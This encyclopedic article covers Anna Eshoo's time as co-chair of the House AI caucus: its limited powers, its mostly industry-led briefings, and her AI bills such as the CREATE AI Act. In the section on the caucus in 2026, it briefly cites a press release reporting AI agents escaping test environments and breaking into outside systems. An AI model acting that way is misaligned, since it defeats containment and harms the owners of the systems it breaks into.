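# Anna Eshoo as Co-Chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus

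## The caucus and what a co-chair can do

Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, represented part of Silicon Valley in the US House of Representatives from January 1993 to January 2025. Her district in her last term was California's 16th. She sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles health, telecommunications and consumer protection, and led the Democrats on its health subcommittee. From January 2023 until she left Congress, she and the Texas Republican Michael McCaul co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, a bipartisan group of House members.

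The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus says on its website that it exists to teach policymakers how progress in AI affects technology, the economy and society, and to help Americans get as much good as possible out of that progress. In practice, it brings in experts from universities, government and companies to talk to members and their staff. The caucus is not a committee and cannot pass or amend a bill. Under House rules, its co-chairs also have few resources beyond those of their own offices.

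### What House rules allow a caucus

The House formally classifies a registered caucus as a Congressional Member Organization, or CMO. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations*, members form one by writing to the committee, which manages the House's internal affairs, and giving the group's name, purpose and officers, and the aides who will work on it. The committee must approve the request. Registration lasts for one Congress, the two-year term between House elections, so a caucus must register again after each election to keep its status.

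A CMO gets little in return. According to *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (Eckman, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, a caucus may ask to use internal House mail and to have a page on the House intranet and a postbox. Members may lend it their staff's time, mention it in official communications and give it a section of their official websites. But a CMO has no legal identity and cannot employ anyone. It has no office, separate website or free postage, and it cannot buy stationery with official funds. Members may not use their office allowances to support it as an independent body. Neither the caucus nor its members may accept money, goods or services from private individuals or organizations to support it, although members may spend their own money.

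The ban on private support matters for this caucus because AI is the main business of many companies in and around Eshoo's district. The ban does not prevent company staff from speaking at caucus events. Many caucuses invite outside speakers, and Eckman records a long-standing complaint that caucuses help special interests win undue attention.

The public register shows how thin the AI caucus's staffing was. *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (Committee on House Administration, 2023) lists one aide from Eshoo's office and one from McCaul's as its contacts. McCaul's aide was also the contact for the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus. The committee's September 2024 edition lists the same two aides, with McCaul's now also covering the Ahmadiyya Muslim Caucus. A few larger caucuses, eleven in the Congress of 2021 and 2022, have held a special status that lets members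 pool staff and salaries. Among other conditions, a group must already share employees with at least 30 House offices, which would have meant nearly every member's office in a caucus the size of Eshoo's.

These limits date from 1995. Before then, the House recognized a kind of caucus that had far more access to House resources, and some of these groups became powerful. The Democratic Study Group, which liberal and moderate Democrats founded in 1959, had paid staff who wrote briefing papers on coming votes. Eckman writes that by 1977, two thirds of the legislative assistants in a House survey relied heavily on its material for bills scheduled for the floor. Critics objected that such groups could take unlimited sums from lobbyists and escape the spending rules that bound individual members. The House abolished the old category and created CMOs in its place. A caucus in 2023 could still brief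 members, but it could not build a research office like the Democratic Study Group's.

Eckman counts 408 registered CMOs in the Congress before Eshoo became co-chair, and some observers argue that caucuses are so numerous that they have lost their significance. The registers from Eshoo's term include caucuses for candy, chicken, cigars and bourbon. The argument for caucuses is that they help most when responsibility for an issue is scattered, as it was for AI. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told a Politico event in September 2019 that technology issues were split among seven House committees. "It means that no committee is in charge of AI," he said, according to MeriTalk. A caucus could at least bring together members of all seven committees.

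### Committees and the AI Task Force

Committees hold the formal power over a bill. A committee can hold a markup, the meeting at which its members amend a bill and vote on it, and can then report the bill to the full House. In 2024 the House Science Committee took up Eshoo and McCaul's CREATE AI Act, a bill to give a shared national AI research service a permanent basis in law. *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup* introduces it as a bill "sponsored by Representatives Eshoo and McCaul". Their caucus had no part in the vote, and neither did Eshoo, who did not sit on the Science Committee.

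During her term the House also gained an AI body with more standing than the caucus. On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Each leader appointed twelve members to represent the main committees with jurisdiction over AI. According to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), the group was to consult those committees and write a comprehensive report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and then a vice chair of the caucus, became its chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, its co-chair. Eshoo and the caucus's other vice chair, Don Beyer of Virginia, were members, but McCaul was not.

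Members join a caucus by choice, whereas the Task Force got its authority from both party leaders, who commissioned it to produce a report. It delivered the report on December 17, 2024, about two weeks before Eshoo's term ended. In the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, Lieu called the report "only the first step". Like the caucus, the Task Force could not report bills to the House, and it did not continue into the next Congress. In June 2025 Beyer said that members of both parties had been urging Johnson to create a successor but that lawmakers were unsure whether he would, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025).

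This overlap makes Eshoo's influence harder to measure. She did some of her AI work in 2024 as one of the Task Force's 24 members, and the leaders had appointed her caucus's vice chair to chair it.

### From Delaney and Olson to Eshoo and McCaul

John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, launched the caucus for the 115th Congress with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus' *Our Mission* dates their announcement to May 24, 2017, but the Office of Rep. John Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress* adds that Delaney "first founded" the group in 2015. Both can be true because a caucus has to register anew in every Congress, so 2017 was probably a relaunch with a Republican partner. Eshoo was a member from 2017, when the announcement named her among five members besides the co-chairs, all five of them Democrats.

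| Congress | Co-chairs | Vice chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2019) | John Delaney (D), Pete Olson (R) | |
| 116th (2019–2021) | Jerry McNerney (D), Pete Olson (R) | |
| 117th (2021–2023) | Jerry McNerney (D), Anthony Gonzalez (R) | Anna Eshoo (D), Michael McCaul (R) |
| 118th (2023–2025) | Anna Eshoo (D), Michael McCaul (R) | Don Beyer (D), Jay Obernolte (R) |
| 119th (2025–2027) | Don Beyer (D), Doris Matsui (D), Michael McCaul (R), Jay Obernolte (R) | |

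At the start the caucus had no program of bills, which Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) described as rare for a congressional caucus. Its motto was "Educate then Legislate", according to *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, from the Office of Rep. Pete Olson. Its officers introduced bills as individual members. Delaney and Olson introduced one in 2017 for a federal advisory committee on AI, and McNerney, a California Democrat, introduced one in 2019 to help federal agencies adopt the technology. The co-chairs did not have to agree on policy. MeriTalk reported that at the 2019 Politico event, McNerney wanted standards for data security and algorithmic bias, while Olson asked for a "soft, soft touch" and trust in the private sector.

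Eshoo became an officer of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus in the 117th Congress, when McNerney and Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, announced that she and McCaul would join them as vice chairs. The surviving text of the caucus's announcement is undated, but it must have been written between January 2021, when that Congress began, and the spring of 2022. It describes AI Across America, a series of regional forums, as upcoming, and TheBridge's *Community connecting tech, policy and politics* advertised the kickoff event, with Eshoo, for June 2, 2022.

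McNerney and Gonzalez both left Congress in January 2023, and the vice chairs succeeded them. The register of March 2, 2023 lists Eshoo and McCaul as chairs, and TIME's *Anna Eshoo*, a profile published later that year, dates the start of her term to January. When Eshoo left two years later, both of the vice chairs then serving became co-chairs. The post went to people already in line for it, so holding it is weak evidence of standing in the wider House.

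The caucus Eshoo took over was small but had grown. Olson and McNerney gave its membership as 24 in September 2019. By February 2023 it had 32 of the House's 435 voting members, according to Goba (2023), in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*. Membership is a poor guide to the caucus's reach. In GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, McNerney said that its meetings drew about 15 members on average, in rooms often packed with staff, while most caucus meetings were poorly attended. Recruiting was one of the caucus's stated priorities for 2023, but it is hard to establish whether it succeeded, because each caucus keeps its own membership list and the House register lists only the officers.

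### What the four officers brought

Eshoo told TIME that her main task was bringing in subject experts to help policymakers draw up a road map for regulating AI. Goba reported that in early 2023 the caucus wanted to place aides who understood AI in members' offices and build an education program for the rest of Congress. The caucus also gave informal input when AI came up in committees.

McCaul's concern was China. He told Goba that he planned to work with the Commerce Department to end all exports of American AI technology there. The caucus gave him no means of doing so, but he had leverage with the department as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees the law on export controls.

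The two vice chairs had more technical training than most of their colleagues. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI, as MeriTalk noted when he took over the Task Force, and Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* describes him as a computer engineer and video game developer by trade. He told Goba that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the biggest risks of AI did not include "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes". He also worried that the European Union, which was then finishing its AI Act, might discourage innovation with its "aggressive" approach.

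Beyer, who was 72 when Congress began paying attention to ChatGPT, was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University, partly to inform his legislative work. He had spent eight years on the Science Committee, according to Augusta Free Press' *Rep. Don Beyer to serve on bipartisan task force on artificial intelligence*. In February 2023 he was worried about students cheating their way through school. A year later, in the Falls Church News-Press (2024), his list of issues for the Task Force had grown to include safety and security, transparency, elections, the future of work, civil rights, health care and suicide prevention.

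The four officers agreed that Congress needed to learn about AI but had rather different ideas about what it should do afterwards. The caucus could function despite these differences because it had no votes to hold.

### The caucus in 2026

Beyer, Obernolte, McCaul and Doris Matsui, a Democrat from Sacramento, lead the caucus in 2026. The Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), dated February 2, and the caucus's website both list all four as chairs.

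Since November 19, 2026, the House has also had a separate AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Beyer, George Whitesides of California and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) presents it as a response to growing security risks, including recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. The founding members include Obernolte, Matsui and Sam Liccardo, who holds Eshoo's former seat. The new caucus intends to draft AI safety proposals and endorse existing bills, a more openly legislative program than the one Eshoo inherited.

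A caucus has to give the House only its name, purpose, officers and some staff contacts. House registers therefore show that Eshoo was co-chair throughout the 118th Congress, but not which meetings she called or which bills she promoted.

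## The briefings and who gave them

The caucus held at least four briefings in 2023, Eshoo's first year as co-chair, according to press reports and participants' accounts. The speakers came mostly from companies that develop AI: Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI and C3 AI. The caucus had begun its AI Across America forums in 2022, when Eshoo was a vice chair.

### AI Across America

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus ran the forums with SeedAI, a nonprofit that helps communities get access to AI tools, training and jobs. The caucus wanted to make AI education, training and research available to communities across the country. It planned to hear from experts in different fields and regions before announcing what the project would produce.

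Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) co-hosted the first forum, in June 2022. In its invitation, TheBridge named 16 organizations whose people would join Eshoo. Fourteen were companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir. The breakout discussions were off the record, and their topics included equity in AI, what communities need to build it, and the people and tools needed to test it.

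Austin Carson, SeedAI's founder, described the first two forums in a talk that October, transcribed in Quorum's *Building AI Across America* (2022). One main subject at Stanford was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), then a proposal for a shared federal service that would give researchers and students computing power, data and tools. The second forum, on Chicago's South Side, dealt more with residents' experiences and outsiders' mistaken assumptions about them. In his *Written Comments* to a Senate forum in 2023, Carson listed Palo Alto, Chicago, Houston and Washington as the program's first-year stops.

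According to the Wilson Center's short biography, *Austin Carson*, Carson had been McCaul's legislative director and had then set up the Washington office of Nvidia, whose chips power most AI training. In the October talk he advised people who deal with Congress for a living to "be intentional about working with the AI caucus" and to "add value in a way that does also address your concerns". He also warned them against trying to capture the groups that do the teaching. The caucus had no staff or budget, so this kind of outside help was useful to it, and companies had reasons to offer it.

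Carson of SeedAI also urged Congress to give the NAIRR, the subject of Eshoo and McCaul's CREATE AI Act, its full proposed funding of $2.6 billion over an initial six years.

### The 2023 sessions

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the earliest known briefing of Eshoo's term, in January 2023. TIME reports that she hosted him for lawmakers and their staff but does not describe what he told them. In an online comment that mentions his goals for 2023, Clark listed teaching policymakers first among his policy team's three main tasks. He later told Axios (2024) that Anthropic wanted to be "quite honest brokers" who generate information and pass it on.

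In the last week of March the caucus held an AI primer with IBM and Carson. In the invitation, which Axios (2023) quoted, the organizers wrote that "there is a clear lack of understanding of what AI is" and that "we aim to remedy that in Congress." They also mentioned how widely companies and others use AI, how it affects everyday life, and what it can and cannot do.

IBM wanted Congress to regulate AI according to the risk of each use, so that a chatbot's medical advice would get more scrutiny than its restaurant tips. Christopher Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, told Axios that consumer products such as ChatGPT carried fundamentally different risks from IBM's AI work.

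Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came in May, and accounts differ on who hosted him. The best-documented event is a dinner at the Capitol on May 15. NBC News' *House members to host bipartisan dinner with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* names Mike Johnson, who was not yet Speaker, and Ted Lieu as the hosts. The dinner was open only to members. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) puts attendance at 60 House members. Altman had ChatGPT write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, and then a speech for Johnson introducing it.

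The New York Times also reports that Altman briefed dozens of members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and the House AI caucus that month. According to TIME, Eshoo hosted him in May for lawmakers and staff. Since the dinner excluded staff, TIME was probably describing a separate caucus briefing. Gulf News gives some support for this, reporting that Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, attended a bipartisan briefing with Altman while visiting Washington in May, but it does not name the host. Neither TIME nor the New York Times gives a date for the caucus session.

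Others besides Eshoo helped bring Altman to Washington. Speaker Kevin McCarthy told Fox News (2023) in April that he had spoken with Altman about addressing members, and Goba (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress*, described the visit as part of an effort by House leaders. Altman also testified in the Senate, briefed its Intelligence Committee and dined with more than a dozen senators. By early June he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, so any separate briefing Eshoo hosted would have been one of many meetings.

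SeedAI names the caucus among the partners it began working with in early 2023 on a mass public "red-teaming" exercise, held that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail so that its developers can find the weaknesses. SeedAI first tried the format with students at Houston Community College and Howard University. Carson says the final event drew thousands of people, who tested several companies' language models for bias, potential harms and security flaws. Neither account describes what the caucus contributed.

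On September 21 the caucus held a panel called "Advancing AI: Real-World Applications". Tom Siebel, the chief executive of the business software company C3 AI, spoke about how government could handle the risks. He called for "straightforward legislation" to keep AI safe, according to *Congressional AI Caucus Convenes Panel on Advancing AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin. Dated reports of caucus sessions in 2024 are hard to find. Three of the caucus's four officers joined the House AI Task Force that February, which may have left them less time for the caucus.

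### Eshoo's case for learning first

Eshoo argued that members needed these sessions because few had a technical background and they would soon have to vote on AI. "I didn't move from an AI position at Google and then land in Congress," she told TIME. "We need to bring people in to educate us." She asked how a member could decide on any AI bill without understanding the technology and its reach.

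She made the case again at a Washington Post event after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. According to TechNet, an association of technology executives that sponsored the event, she said, "You have to understand something before you legislate," or the resulting law could have serious flaws. She said teaching members was "like getting socks on an octopus" because so much was reaching them at once. She thought hearing from industry leaders and experts could give them "a comfort level" with the subject.

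Eshoo made this argument in an interview with TechNet's president, which was part of AI for America, a $25 million publicity campaign. TechNet had announced that the campaign would "educate policymakers and opinion leaders" about AI's benefits and support regulation that was "right, not rushed". Eshoo's call for education could therefore suit an industry that wanted Congress to take its time.

Leaders in both parties said members should gather information before drafting anything, but they had different purposes. McCarthy made the point on Fox News while criticizing the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, for already proposing a framework for AI rules. In June 2023, before the briefings had finished, Eshoo joined Lieu and the Colorado Republican Ken Buck in proposing a national commission on AI regulation.

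Anna Lenhart, a former technology policy aide to Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, told Gulf News that Congress's job was to understand a technology's effects on society, including its risks and benefits, rather than its "nuts and bolts". Others who shared this view said members had already introduced bills on data protection and algorithm audits that could address most problems of generative AI. Eshoo's standard may have been no stricter than Lenhart's, since a member could understand AI's "reach" without being able to build a model. But testimony from people affected by AI does more to help members meet that standard than a primer on how AI works.

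### Companies as teachers

The more serious objection is to who gave the briefings. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, said of Altman in the New York Times, "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder." She argued that his proposals for licensing and testing AI could favor established companies such as his. In the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help*, she advised members to ask how any company's suggestion would affect its profits. She also worried that executives' warnings about human extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing.

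OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 123 companies, universities and trade associations that spent a total of $94 million in the first quarter of 2023 lobbying the federal government on issues including AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The total also covers other issues, so the amount spent on AI alone was probably much smaller. The spending has no direct connection to the caucus, which could not accept private support, and briefing a caucus is different from lobbying it.

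Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought it was dangerous to assume that Congress could not understand AI without help. In Gulf News she called this idea "a convenient narrative" that moved accountability from elected officials to the industry. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had argued that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible and that companies should set the "reasonable boundaries" themselves. Eshoo instead wanted members of Congress to learn enough to write the rules, but her caucus got much of its instruction from the companies that those rules would cover.

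Zoe Lofgren, another Silicon Valley Democrat and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, rejected the suggestion that companies were steering Congress. She told the Los Angeles Times that no technology company had lobbied her on what to do about AI, and that she had not heard of any that had lobbied her colleagues. "It's our responsibility to write whatever it is we're going to write," she said. Her answer addresses direct lobbying, but a briefing can influence what members see as a problem even if no one asks for a vote. An anonymous source in the same article described senior people in Washington who thought Altman seemed "like a good guy" and were inclined to let events play out.

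Robin Swanson, who had run campaigns for state privacy laws, praised Eshoo and Ro Khanna, a fellow Silicon Valley Democrat, for their proactive positions on regulating technology. Swanson's wariness of industry influence makes her praise more credible. She said technology lobbyists had once asked her to change seven words in a long California privacy bill, which would have defeated its purpose. Eshoo was also trying to hold large social media platforms accountable for algorithms that spread harmful content, which went against the interests of companies near her district. This is evidence that company briefings did not dictate Eshoo's positions, but it is little help in judging their influence on the other members in the room, many of whom knew less about the industry than she did.

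A member who went to both the IBM and OpenAI briefings would have heard competing interests, because IBM wanted to separate its products from ChatGPT, while OpenAI wanted powerful models to require licenses. But both companies are developers, and none of the speakers named in these reports represented a union, a consumer group or a civil rights organization. The reports may exaggerate the imbalance, because journalists are more likely to write about a famous chief executive than a professor, and the Congressional AI Caucus says it also draws on universities and government.

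Other organizers mixed their speakers. For a July 2023 session on AI policy with the Congressional Internet Caucus, the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2023) put a consumer advocate from Public Knowledge and Lenhart, by then at George Washington University, alongside speakers from an AI company and a technology trade association. Schumer's third AI briefing for senators that summer featured government scientists and research officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing on AI*. Congress could find speakers without a commercial stake. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, wanted a permanent source of them and planned a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, the in-house research agency that Congress stopped funding in the 1990s.

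### Other lessons for Congress

McCarthy reached more House members than the caucus did. He had taken a group of them to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a short course in 2022, and in April 2023 he invited every member to a session with the MIT professors Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Mądry. Members described the session to Goba as an "AI 101 course". This teaching also had a link to industry, since by June Mądry had taken leave from MIT to work at OpenAI.

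Congressional staff could take a fuller course at Stanford, where 28 of them spent three days in August 2023, according to Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023). The syllabus from Stanford HAI (2023) covers the basics of machine learning, biased data, foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Most of the teachers were academics, but Clark of Anthropic and speakers from Google and Meta also took part. Stanford scheduled the course again for August 2026. In September 2025, Clark described plans for a major Anthropic expansion in Washington to prepare lawmakers for AI's effects on industry, according to Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025).

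The caucus's own effect is hard to isolate because so many briefings were available. McNerney estimated attendance at about 15 members a meeting in GovCIO Media & Research and 18 or 20 in Gulf News, but both estimates describe the years before Eshoo took over. The closest figure for Eshoo's term is the "dozens" whom Altman briefed, which combines her caucus with a Senate committee. The dinner that Johnson and Lieu hosted drew nearly twice as many members as the whole caucus had in February 2023.

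The public accounts of the caucus's 2023 briefings include no attendance lists or transcripts, and nobody appears to have tested what members knew before and after. A House member could have heard the MIT professors in April, then dined with Altman and attended a caucus briefing in May. If that member later voted differently on an AI bill, nobody could tell which of the three events had changed the vote.

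## The bills she introduced

Eshoo introduced or helped introduce at least five AI bills in the 118th Congress. None became law, and only one, the CREATE AI Act, won committee approval. All four caucus officers introduced that bill together and promoted it as the work of the caucus's leaders. Eshoo and one to three colleagues introduced each of the other four. She cited her caucus title when promoting some of them, but McCaul was not an original sponsor of any of the four.

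### From the 2020 law to the CREATE AI Act

Building and testing advanced AI models takes a lot of computing power and data, and few universities can afford as much of either as the largest companies can. According to the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), access to these resources is often limited to "very large technology companies", which makes the research community less diverse.

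Eshoo had worked on this problem before she was a caucus officer. In June 2020 she, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act. The bill proposed a task force to draw up a roadmap for the NAIRR, which Inside Tech Media's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2020) called a "national research cloud". The task force's twelve members would first investigate whether such a service was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*. Congress included the proposal in the annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The White House announced the task force in June 2021 in *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*. The task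 force published its plan on January 24, 2023, in Eshoo's first month as co-chair.

The 2020 proposal is Eshoo's clearest legislative success on AI, although she shares the credit. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who co-founded the Senate's AI caucus, also worked to establish the task force. *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, published by Heinrich's office, traces the recommendation for a NAIRR to the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, and credits Stanford HAI with developing the concept.

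### How the NAIRR would work

Eshoo, McCaul, Beyer and Obernolte introduced the CREATE AI Act, H.R. 5077, on July 28, 2023. Barnabi's *AI Caucus introduces legislation to ‘spur groundbreaking scientific research’* gives each member's reason for supporting it. Eshoo wanted researchers outside a few large companies to have powerful tools, and McCaul wanted the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries. Beyer spoke of students like himself, and Obernolte hoped to help small technology firms.

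The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, would have had a year to set up the NAIRR. A steering subcommittee of federal agencies, led by the head of the White House science office, would approve its operating plan, request its budget and review its performance every year. An NSF program office with at least three full-time employees would oversee daily work. It would choose a nongovernmental organization or consortium to run the service through a competition, and could replace an operator that performed badly.

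Researchers, teachers and students based in the United States could use the NAIRR if they belonged to a university, nonprofit, federal agency or federally funded research center. People at small businesses could too, but only if the business had received federal funding. The bill excluded anyone working for certain foreign governments.

Users would get four kinds of help:

- computing power, including commercial cloud services and structured access to AI models
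- datasets, with a shared "commons" for data, code and models
- training and technical support
- testbeds, which are facilities for measuring and evaluating AI systems

The bill also gave preference to safety research, broadly defined. A "significant percentage" of each year's computing power had to go to projects focused mainly on matters such as safety, security, privacy, ethics or civil rights. When demand exceeded supply, those projects would get priority consideration. The bill did not define "significant," so the people running the program would have had to decide. They could charge fees but had to offer a free tier.

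H.R. 5077 did not authorize a specific sum. Participating agencies could contribute money or equipment, and the listed resources were "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress would have to fund them separately. Carson of SeedAI wanted $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Heinrich put $30 million for the NAIRR into a spending bill for fiscal year 2025, about 7 percent of that annual amount.

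The bill did not specify a sum, which made it easier to support because members worried about cost could answer that Congress would decide each year what to spend. The omission also made it uncertain how far the NAIRR could narrow the gap between university researchers and large companies, since a permanent NAIRR could still be very small.

Large technology companies backed the bill. Microsoft and Anthropic were early supporters, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google and IBM among its endorsers. Three of these companies had briefed the caucus that year. The companies had little reason to object, because the bill put no duties on developers. The NAIRR would also have needed public cloud providers, and Microsoft and Google are among the largest.

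### Approval, lapse and return

The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version on July 31, 2024, and the House Science Committee followed on September 11. By then H.R. 5077 had 56 Democratic and 12 Republican cosponsors, according to AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The bill was ready for a floor vote in both chambers, Axios reported. Neither chamber passed it before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, so it lapsed.

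The NSF had already begun a NAIRR pilot in January 2024, so a law might have duplicated something the government could do without one. Frank Lucas, then the chairman, told the House Science Committee that authorizing the NAIRR would ensure its research could continue. Axios described the pilot as a two-year project, and it rested on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in 2025. The NSF kept the pilot going anyway, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The pilot's survival weakens the claim that the NAIRR urgently needed a law, but it also shows how much the program depended on executive branch decisions.

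Four caucus officers had introduced the CREATE AI Act under Biden. Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced it as H.R. 2385 on March 26, 2025, this time with a Republican, Obernolte, as lead sponsor. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors, including Matsui and Eshoo's successor, Liccardo, but not McCaul. Heinrich and three other senators introduced a companion bill, S.4441, in 2026. One of them, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, argued that it would help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan.

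The House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0 on June 25, 2026. Lofgren said at the meeting that "my friend and former colleague from California, Ms. Eshoo" had originally introduced the bill, and that it had been "ready for the finish line" in the previous Congress (*Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, 2026). The vote is the latest action LegiScan lists for the bill.

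The House Science Committee voted on a substitute text that differed considerably from Eshoo's, although the committee's summary of the markup describes it as making "conforming and technical changes". Under the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), the NSF would set up a permanent NAIRR only if its director judged the pilot successful. The substitute contains no test of success and no deadline.

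The substitute also omits the steering subcommittee, which was still in the version Obernolte introduced, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). It drops the separate program office, leaving the NSF director in charge. It also drops the rule reserving computing power for work on safety, ethics and similar subjects, although the operator would still train new users on those subjects. It keeps the free tier and still does not authorize a sum.

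The unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties supported a national research service. It is weaker evidence that they supported the details of Eshoo's bill, because the committee had removed her guarantee for safety research and made the service conditional.

### A commission on regulation

Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Eshoo introduced the *National AI Commission Act*, H.R. 4223, on June 20, 2023. The bill would have created a 20-member commission, with each party choosing ten members. They would have come from computer science, civil society, industry and the workforce, and government, with no single background making up a majority. The commission would have reviewed how federal agencies oversaw AI, considered whether new bodies were needed, and recommended a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" that sorted AI uses by risk (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

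An interim report, with any urgent proposals, would come six months after the commissioners took office, the final report six months later, and an update a year after that. In the announcement from the Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), Eshoo called the bill "an important first step" and cited her experience as caucus co-chair.

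Supporters wanted different things from the commission. Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the idea of understanding AI before considering how to regulate it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, looked forward to recommendations for regulation and perhaps a new agency. The bill could appeal to both because it postponed the hardest decisions. Critics could therefore accuse it of delaying legislation, and its sponsors anticipated this by including a clause stating that Congress could still legislate while the commission worked.

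Four more members from each party cosponsored the bill, but the Science Committee took no action on it, according to LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023). Eight months after the bill's introduction, House leaders appointed the AI Task Force, made up of members of Congress instead of outside experts.

### AI and biological threats

Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, H.R. 4704, on July 18, 2023. The bill concerned the danger that people could use AI to develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons. Eshoo had raised the subject in a letter in October 2022.

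The bill would have required the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, the federal health department's official for public health emergencies, to assess the risk, monitor global biological threats and include a summary in the National Health Security Strategy, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*. It would have placed no new duties on AI companies. Senators Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a companion bill, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

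Two more Democrats and another Republican later cosponsored the House bill. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee and no further, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). Eshoo was the senior Democrat on that subcommittee, but Republicans held the majority and controlled its agenda, and the bill did not get a vote.

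### Opening up foundation models

Beyer introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 6881, on December 22, 2023, with Eshoo as his only original cosponsor. They used their caucus titles in the announcement. In the Falls Church News-Press (2023), Eshoo said that consumers and policymakers needed to know how developers trained their models and what data they used.

The bill directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to write disclosure rules within nine months. Developers would give some information to the agency and publish the rest. The FTC would consider requiring details of training data, known limitations, computing power and test performance, including how models answered questions about medicine, elections or making biological agents. The agency could punish violations. The bill authorized $10 million for the first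 year and $3 million for each later year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* counted a model as a foundation model only if it could perform, or easily be modified to perform, tasks that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The rules covered its provider if the model had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. The sponsors said they would protect small deployers, but a fairly small company could pass either threshold. The FTC would also consider different rules for open-source models.

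H.R. 6881 lapsed with the 118th Congress. Beyer introduced a new version, H.R. 8094, in March 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) raises the user threshold to 10 million a month, but a provider now needs to meet only one of several tests to be covered. A model's potential to cause significant harm is enough, as is training with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The new bill could therefore cover a dangerous model with few users, which the 2023 bill would not have covered.

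The new version requires most of the listed disclosures, which the earlier version only required the FTC to consider. It also exempts fully open-source models, lets companies redact information for security reasons and drops the findings about copyright lawsuits. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that he had consulted the companies and did not want them to give away their "secret sauce" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026).

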